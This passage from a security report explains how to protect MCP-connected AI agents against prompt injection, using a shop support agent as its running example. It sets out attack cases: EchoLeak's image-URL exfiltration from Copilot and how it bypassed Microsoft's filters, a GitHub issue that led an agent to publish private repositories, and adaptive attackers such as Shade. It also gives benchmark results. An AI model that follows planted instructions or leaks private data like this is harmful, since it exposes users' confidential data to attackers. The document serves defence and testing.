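Companies can replace these individual approvals with central ones. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that lets a security team use the company's login system to decide which MCP servers staff can reach. Employees sign in once and see no further consent screens. InfoQ (2026) reports that the extension is now stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta have adopted it. Central approval removes many prompts that people would probably approve without reading, but a mistake in the central settings affects every employee they cover.

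#### What the rules leave to the deployer

Authorisation remains optional in MCP. According to Model Context Protocol, servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange messages directly with the client should take their credentials from the environment. These servers therefore still face the risks of environment variables unless the deployer adds a broker.

Scopes can also become too broad. A general-purpose client has no built-in way to determine which permissions it will need, so if the server doesn't specify them, the client is supposed to request everything on the server's published list under the protocol. Server developers should keep that list short, start with low-risk read access, and ask for more only when the agent first attempts a privileged operation.

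A narrow scope such as `orders:read` still doesn't specify whose orders the agent may read. AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, points out that checking an OAuth token doesn't determine whether to allow access to a particular record. The protocol's maintainers similarly list trusting a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake.

### What a leaked tool schema reveals

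A tool schema tells the model how to use a tool, but it can also tell an attacker how to misuse it. The shop might write this one for refunds:

```json
{
  "name": "ledger_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order on accounts server fin-02. Amounts over 200 need a manager's code. Finance staff may skip the fraud check.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
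      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "manager_code": { "type": "string" },
      "skip_fraud_check": { "type": "boolean" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

An attacker can learn from this text the name of an internal server and the largest refund that doesn't need a manager's approval. The parameters also show that a caller can turn off the fraud check, so the attacker knows what to make the agent request. Unlike schema tampering, this attack doesn't require control over the tool's definition, only the ability to read it.

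An agent's tool schema may not be hard to obtain. It is in the agent's context, so a customer may be able to get the agent to describe its tools. Error messages and logs can repeat parts of the schema, and anyone who can connect to the MCP server can request the list of tools.

The shop can reveal much less by moving its rules into the server:

```json
{
  "name": "request_refund",
  "description": "Request a refund in euros for the order on this ticket",
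  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["amount"]
  }
}
```

The server now finds the order from the ticket, runs the fraud check every time, and sends large amounts to a manager. The description still includes the currency, because an agent will make mistakes if it has to guess. Developers should cut details that only the server needs and keep those that help the agent call the tool correctly.

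The shop can also offer each user only the tools they need, so the finance staff's assistant has a tool that is hidden from the support agent. Hosts can shorten the list too. In OpenAI's example for GitHub, a session for finding bug reports gets two tools, one for searching issues and one for reading them.

A hidden tool is still dangerous if the server runs it for anyone who knows its name. A former employee may remember the name, or an attacker may guess it from a similar product. The server must therefore check the caller's permission on every call, including calls to tools it didn't list for that caller. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that protection shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how a system works, a principle they called open design. If the server's checks are sound, an attacker who reads a leaked schema learns about the tools but still can't run them without permission.

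### Row-level permissions and filtered results

Databases can enforce the limit to one customer themselves. With row-level permissions, the database adds a condition to every query, so rows that fail the condition never appear in the result. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the shop could turn this on for its orders with two statements:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

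CREATE POLICY one_customer ON orders
  FOR SELECT
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

For ticket T-4821, the broker sets `app.customer_id` to 20417 before it runs the query, so even a query for all orders would return only Dana's. This protects the shop if a developer forgets the customer condition in a new query, a mistake that a check on the tool's arguments might not catch.

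The protection has two easily missed gaps. By default, the policy doesn't apply to the account that owns the table, so the broker has to use a different account. The agent also mustn't be able to send its own SQL, because it could then change the customer number with one more command. If a task requires free-form queries, the shop needs a separate database account for each permission level, so that the login determines what the agent can access, not a setting the agent can change.

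Row-level permissions control which records the agent can read, but a permitted record may contain more than the task needs. Dana's order record may include her phone number and the last digits of her payment card, neither of which helps to locate a parcel. The broker should return only the order number, status and date, removing the other fields before the model reads the result. If the model were instructed not to mention those fields instead, they would still be in its context, and planted text could make the model leak them.

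A company that builds one search index for all its files also has to filter each search by the user's permissions before any text reaches the model. It has to update the index when permissions change, or the assistant may quote a file the user can no longer open. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says that ChatGPT's connected apps don't override the permissions in the source system. That protects a personnel file only if the company has already restricted access to it.

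Confidentiality labels can continue this protection after the agent has read the data.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent with all three can tell it to fetch the private data and send it out, even if none of the tools has a flaw.

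This combination can arise in ordinary work, as a 2025 case shows. An attacker posted an issue in a public GitHub repository. A developer's agent read the issue, followed its instructions to read the developer's private repositories, and published their contents in a public pull request. Ganesan attributes the leak to one token that covered every repository the developer could reach. A token for the public repository alone would have prevented the agent from reading the private data.

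The shop's support agent has all three features as well. The shop can remove any one of them, at a cost:

| Feature removed | How the shop could do it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Let the agent read only public help pages | Answers about a customer's own orders |
| Untrusted content | Let the agent act only on requests from staff | Automatic handling of tickets |
| Outbound channel | Save replies as drafts for staff to send | Immediate replies |

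Row-level permissions offer a better compromise because the only private data the agent can read belongs to the customer who receives the reply. An assistant that reads someone's entire mailbox can't match data to recipients as closely.

Deployers can easily overlook some of the ways an agent can send data out. For example, an agent can leak data by posting a comment on a website or by requesting an image, since the image's URL can contain data.

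#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, relied on an image request to leak data. Copilot searched employees' emails and files together to answer their questions, so an outsider's email could end up in the same context as confidential documents. The security company Aim Security found that an attacker could email instructions that Copilot would follow when it retrieved the message.

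Microsoft had several defences against this, and the attack got past each of them. The email read like a normal message to an employee, so a filter for planted instructions didn't detect it. Another filter removed links to outside sites but missed one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that could pass the request on to an outside server.

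As a result, Copilot could place confidential text in the address of an image, and the employee's browser would send that text to the attacker when loading the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published its findings, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. A host that never loaded outside images automatically would have stopped this attack even though both filters failed.

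#### The Rule of Two

Meta turned Willison's warning into a design rule in October 2025. Under its "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, the deployer should have a person supervise the agent or use another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting a file, so the rule covers some attacks that destroy data as well as those that steal it.

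An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked as safe the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change things. For example, an agent without private data could follow planted text and publish false prices on the shop's website. The rule also relies on human approval for the riskiest tasks, and reviewers often approve too readily.

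Starting a new session resets the count only if the agent loads no saved notes from a session in which it read untrusted text.

### Lockdown Mode and link checks

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode mainly removes the outbound channel. OpenAI released it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal ChatGPT accounts in June. It is optional and intended for people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security staff. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) states that most users don't need it.

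The table lists its main restrictions and a way in which each feature could otherwise leak data.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only | The agent requests an address that contains private data |
| Images in replies | Limited | The browser requests such an address to load an image |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | The agent visits live sites or fills in forms |
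| Network access for code in Canvas, an editing tool | Off | The code sends data to a server |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off | The download request contains data |

A user who turns on Lockdown Mode loses many of ChatGPT's agent features, and search results may be out of date. The restrictions don't depend on the model recognising an attack, so they still apply if malicious text deceives it. But planted text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, and personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat.

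Connected apps are the largest remaining gap for companies. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app in company-managed workspaces, because some work depends on them. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow any actions in apps they don't trust. For trusted apps, it considers reading less risky than writing, and it advises against writing anything that outsiders might see. For example, posting a message in a private channel may be acceptable, but commenting on a public page isn't.

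OpenAI also checks links for users who don't turn on Lockdown Mode. It compares the exact address ChatGPT is about to open with an index of public web pages, which OpenAI's crawler compiles without access to anyone's conversations. An address already in the index is unlikely to contain the user's private data, so ChatGPT can open it automatically. For other addresses, ChatGPT looks for a different source or asks the user before opening the link. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a warning appears only when OpenAI can't verify the destination.

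This check inconveniences users much less than Lockdown Mode, but it interrupts them when they need a brand-new page or a personal link, such as one for a shared document. It also doesn't assess a page's contents, so a well-known public page can still include planted instructions.

An agent can still leak a little data when it opens only public addresses. If an attacker's site has eight indexed pages, the agent's choice of which one to open can reveal up to 3 bits of a secret, and repeated visits could gradually reveal a short one such as a password. Cached browsing prevents this because ChatGPT reads a stored copy and sends no request to the attacker's site.

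## How well agents resist attack in tests

An attacker can leak data through a link or an image only if the agent first follows the planted instructions. Injection tests measure how often agents do this. The newest models do much better on these tests than older ones, but the results depend heavily on who chose the attacks and how many attempts the attacker gets.

### How a test works

To test the shop's support agent, a tester would build a simulated shop with tickets, a customer database and an outbox. The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, such as answering ticket T-4822, and plants instructions in that ticket to do something harmful, such as sending Dana's order record to an outside address.

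After the run, ordinary code checks whether the agent answered the ticket properly and whether Dana's record appears in the outgoing mail. The tester reports the results separately, as a task completion rate and an attack success rate, because an agent that refused to open any ticket would never leak a record but would be useless to the shop.

An attack success rate can be low because the agent never opened the poisoned ticket, because it read the text and ignored it, or because a policy check blocked its attempt to send the record. The rate alone doesn't show whether the model resisted the attack or the system around it did, so *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) records whether the text reached the model, whether the model attempted the attacker's goal, whether a control blocked the attempt, and whether the goal was achieved. It doesn't count sessions that timed out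 as successful defences.

### AgentDojo and saturated tests

Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024, and it became the standard test of how well agents resist attack. The developers of Progent, ToolFence, CaMeL and FIDES all tested their defences on it. It checks the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated services.

In these tests, newer models resisted most attacks without any added defence. Planted text succeeded against GPT-4o 39.9% of the time in Progent's tests, but against DeepSeek-v4-pro only 6.1% of the time in ActGov's. Liu planted text in 24 AgentDojo tasks, and it reached OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's goal. A follow-up tested three other models, using a separate model to rewrite the planted text and try again after a failed attack. None of the three attempted the attacker's goal in any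 of the 209 usable cases.

A test is saturated when nearly every model gets a near-perfect score. It then no longer shows which models are better or whether a defence works, because almost no attacks succeed even without the defence. AgentDojo's tasks are also public, so models may have seen them in training.

The companies have dropped several older tests for the same reason. OpenAI no longer uses two of its own, one for connected apps and one for search and function calls. Anthropic retired a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

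### Results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the previous generation also resisted direct attacks better than those in outside content.

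The internal test uses GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI also trains its models to resist GPT-Red's attacks, so part of the improvement may apply only to attacks of that style.

Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. It then builds benchmarks from the attacks that work on several models. On 1,810 of these attacks, an attacker's estimated chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

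In July, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0%. Anthropic also reported results for Opus 5 and a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, on an expanded set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios.

| Model | 1,130 attacks: one attempt | 1,130 attacks: within 15 | 1,804 attacks: one attempt | 1,804 attacks: within 15 | 1,810 attacks: within 15 |
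|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | – | 8.5% |

Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two sets, and Sol's also rose, so comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% doesn't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack.

The sets of 1,804 and 1,810 attacks are a closer match, since both come from Gray Swan's competitions in the first half of 2026, but the models were set up differently. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards turned on, while Anthropic's models ran without their protections against injection but with other classifiers. Models that people attacked in the competitions also tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because some of the attacks were written for them. From these figures, Claude models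 appear to resist these attacks better than Astra, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

These models are no longer the newest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. A deployer that upgrades should look for results on the new model rather than assume it is at least as resistant, because a more capable model can be less resistant. In Anthropic's own tests on browser tasks without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 but only 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, a less capable model.

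### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then:

```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 0.002, k = 15
P = 1 − 0.998^15 = 0.030, or 3.0%
```

The formula predicts 3.0% for Opus 5, but Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding in the single-attempt rate doesn't explain the gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is wider for Sol, where the formula predicts 38% from a single-attempt rate of 3.1%, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

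The formula fails mainly because some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. Imagine a test with 30 scenarios. In 29 of them no attack ever works, and in the other one each attempt has a 6% chance:

```
one attempt:   0.06 / 30              = 0.2%
15 attempts:   (1 − 0.94^15) / 30     = 0.60 / 30 = 2.0%
```

This invented example matches both of Anthropic's figures, but so would many other mixtures. Repeated attempts help the attacker only in the weak scenario, so the average rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

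Attempts within one scenario also aren't independent. Many attacks use the same trick, such as presenting the harmful step as a condition for finishing the task. A model that ignores one of these attacks will probably ignore the next.

Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases overall. The rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it called other tools. The shop's agent is in the last group, so the overall rate probably overstates its risk from these attacks.

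Averages can mislead a deployer in the other direction too. If the shop's agent resembled the weak scenario in the example, an attacker who sent 100 tickets would have a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once. If it resembled any of the others, all 100 would fail. The formula gives 18%, which is wrong in both cases. The shop can find out which case applies only by testing its own agent with its own tools and tickets.

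An attacker can also make many attempts by targeting many people, as in Anthropic's example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, one agent in a thousand would follow the email on average. But agents that run the same model tend to fail on the same text, so that average might come from most emails achieving nothing and an occasional one working on many agents.

### Attackers who adapt

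Gray Swan's benchmark uses fixed attacks that people wrote before the test, often against other models. An adaptive attacker instead watches how the target responds and revises the attack until it works.

Nasr and colleagues argued for adaptive tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). An attacker can study a defence after a developer has chosen it, so a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against one designed for it. The researchers' adaptive attacks got past published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

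Anthropic runs adaptive tests in coding with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. In the last column, the models are also protected by the probes that scan tool results in auto mode.

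| Model | Original Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Only 0.4% of single attempts on the fixed set succeeded against Opus 5, but 91% of attempts by the stronger Shade did. Probes helped a lot, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

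Anthropic treats this as a stress test rather than an estimate of real risk. Shade practised on the same scenarios it was tested on, whereas most attackers don't know the details of their target. A defender would also have many chances to notice 200 attempts. That argument is stronger for the shop's private agent than for a product like Claude Code, because anyone can subscribe to Claude Code and practise on their own computer, where no victim can see the failed attempts.

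#### When a safeguard weakens the agent

The results for Fable 5.1 depend partly on a classifier designed to guard against a different danger. When it suspects that a request involves hacking, it passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. During the stronger Shade test, it passed on about 64% of requests, including all those that led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself.

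This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks too, because the classifier didn't pick requests at random and the ones it passed on may have been harder to resist. Opus 5 and Fable 5 also failed on some requests that they answered themselves. But the fallback seems to have made coding agents easier to redirect. In July, before Anthropic included the fallback in these tests, the original Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. With the fallback, the rate was 2.68%, and Opus 4.8 served 57% of the requests. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

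#### Several layers together

In a browser test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. With auto mode, an attack has to get past the probes, the agent and the reviewer model, so an error in one layer matters less.

The zero applies only to fixed attacks, which Anthropic's testers developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models. An attacker who could practise against auto mode itself might do better, as Shade did against the models.

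### Testing the system around the model

In Liu's main benchmark, a script replaces the model and issues the harmful call directly, as if an attacker had already taken control of the agent. The test measures whether the surrounding system carries out the call. The results therefore don't depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

The benchmark is based on eight security invariants, rules that must hold for every call. The table gives a simplified version of each, with an example of what it would stop at the shop.

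| Invariant | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Descriptions grant no authority | The courier's tool description claims permission to send customer emails |
| Approval can't replace a missing permission | A staff member approves sending Dana's record to a stranger |
| The system works out which resource a call will really use | A call names one customer's file but opens another's |
| Permission belongs to one caller | A different agent uses the support agent's access |
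| Permission covers named operations and resources, and can end | The agent looks up an order after the shop has revoked its access |
| Labelled data goes only to destinations that accept it | The agent pipes personal details to the courier |
| Every refusal leaves its own record | The log of an earlier call is the only evidence of a blocked one |
| Protocol and approval checks apply to the current request | The agent reuses the approval for one refund to make a second |

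Liu ran 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows on five configurations. Connection checks include scanning tool descriptions, checking who owns a resource and asking for approval. Liu's own runtime, HCP, enforces all eight invariants, as does the gateway, which is a separate program.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on execution | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
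| Connection checks, every prompt approved | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| Connection checks, high-risk prompts declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| HCP | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Gateway | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

The perfect scores for HCP and the gateway are not surprising, since Liu designed the attacks around the invariants and wrote both programs to enforce them. Their equal scores suggest that a fairly simple gateway can protect a deployer as well as a special runtime if it makes the same checks. The middle rows show the weakness of relying on approval. Approving everything let most attacks through, and declining every high-risk prompt blocked 11 legitimate workflows.

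Liu also removed HCP's checks one at a time. Without the check that a call matches an existing permission, six more attacks succeeded. Removing some other checks didn't change the results of the 18 attacks, but narrower tests showed that it created security gaps. For example, when HCP relied on the caller's description of a resource instead of identifying the resource independently, it allowed an unauthorised read. An unchanged score on a general attack test is therefore not enough reason to remove a check.

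#### With live models and real servers

In the AgentDojo sessions, DeepSeek-v4-pro achieved four of the attacker's goals when nothing checked its calls, including a transfer of money and a phishing message to a colleague. With HCP or the gateway in place, the model still made ten calls aimed at the attacker's operations, and HCP and the gateway blocked them all. Ten calls is a small sample, and the overall difference in successful attacks was not statistically significant.

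The checks also stopped agents from completing some ordinary tasks. In the follow-up with three other models, agents completed 68 of 69 ordinary tasks without checks, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. Liu derived the permissions from the benchmark's solutions, so an agent that approached a task differently could fail. A deployer has no such solutions and would have to write broader permissions, which would let more useful work through but perhaps also more attacks.

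Tests on real MCP servers exposed a gap in checks that treat each call separately. Both programs tested let an agent copy a secret into a file if it had permission to read the secret and write to that file. A stricter rule that restricted all writes after the agent read a secret stopped the copying but also blocked an unrelated note. Handles, which give the agent a reference to the secret instead of its text, worked better. The system moved the data only to destinations that accepted it. Handles did not protect a secret that the agent already knew or that someone had mislabelled.

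### Whether injection can be eliminated

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated, because language models don't firmly separate instructions from data. It therefore advises developers to reduce the risk and limit what a successful attack can do.

The companies' progress since then is compatible with this view. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks means that an attacker who uses known techniques will fail more often, but a test can't establish that every attack will fail, because it covers only the attacks that someone has tried. Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade found attacks that the original version had missed in the same scenarios.

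A lower attack success rate is still valuable, because attackers who need more attempts leave more evidence in the logs, and casual attackers may give up. A low rate may be enough when an attack can do little harm. If the shop ran an agent that could only read public help pages and reply to the person who asked, a successful injection would at worst produce a bad answer.

The shop would still need to limit access to customer records, for example with row-level permissions, which give the same protection whether attacks succeed 0.1% or 91% of the time.
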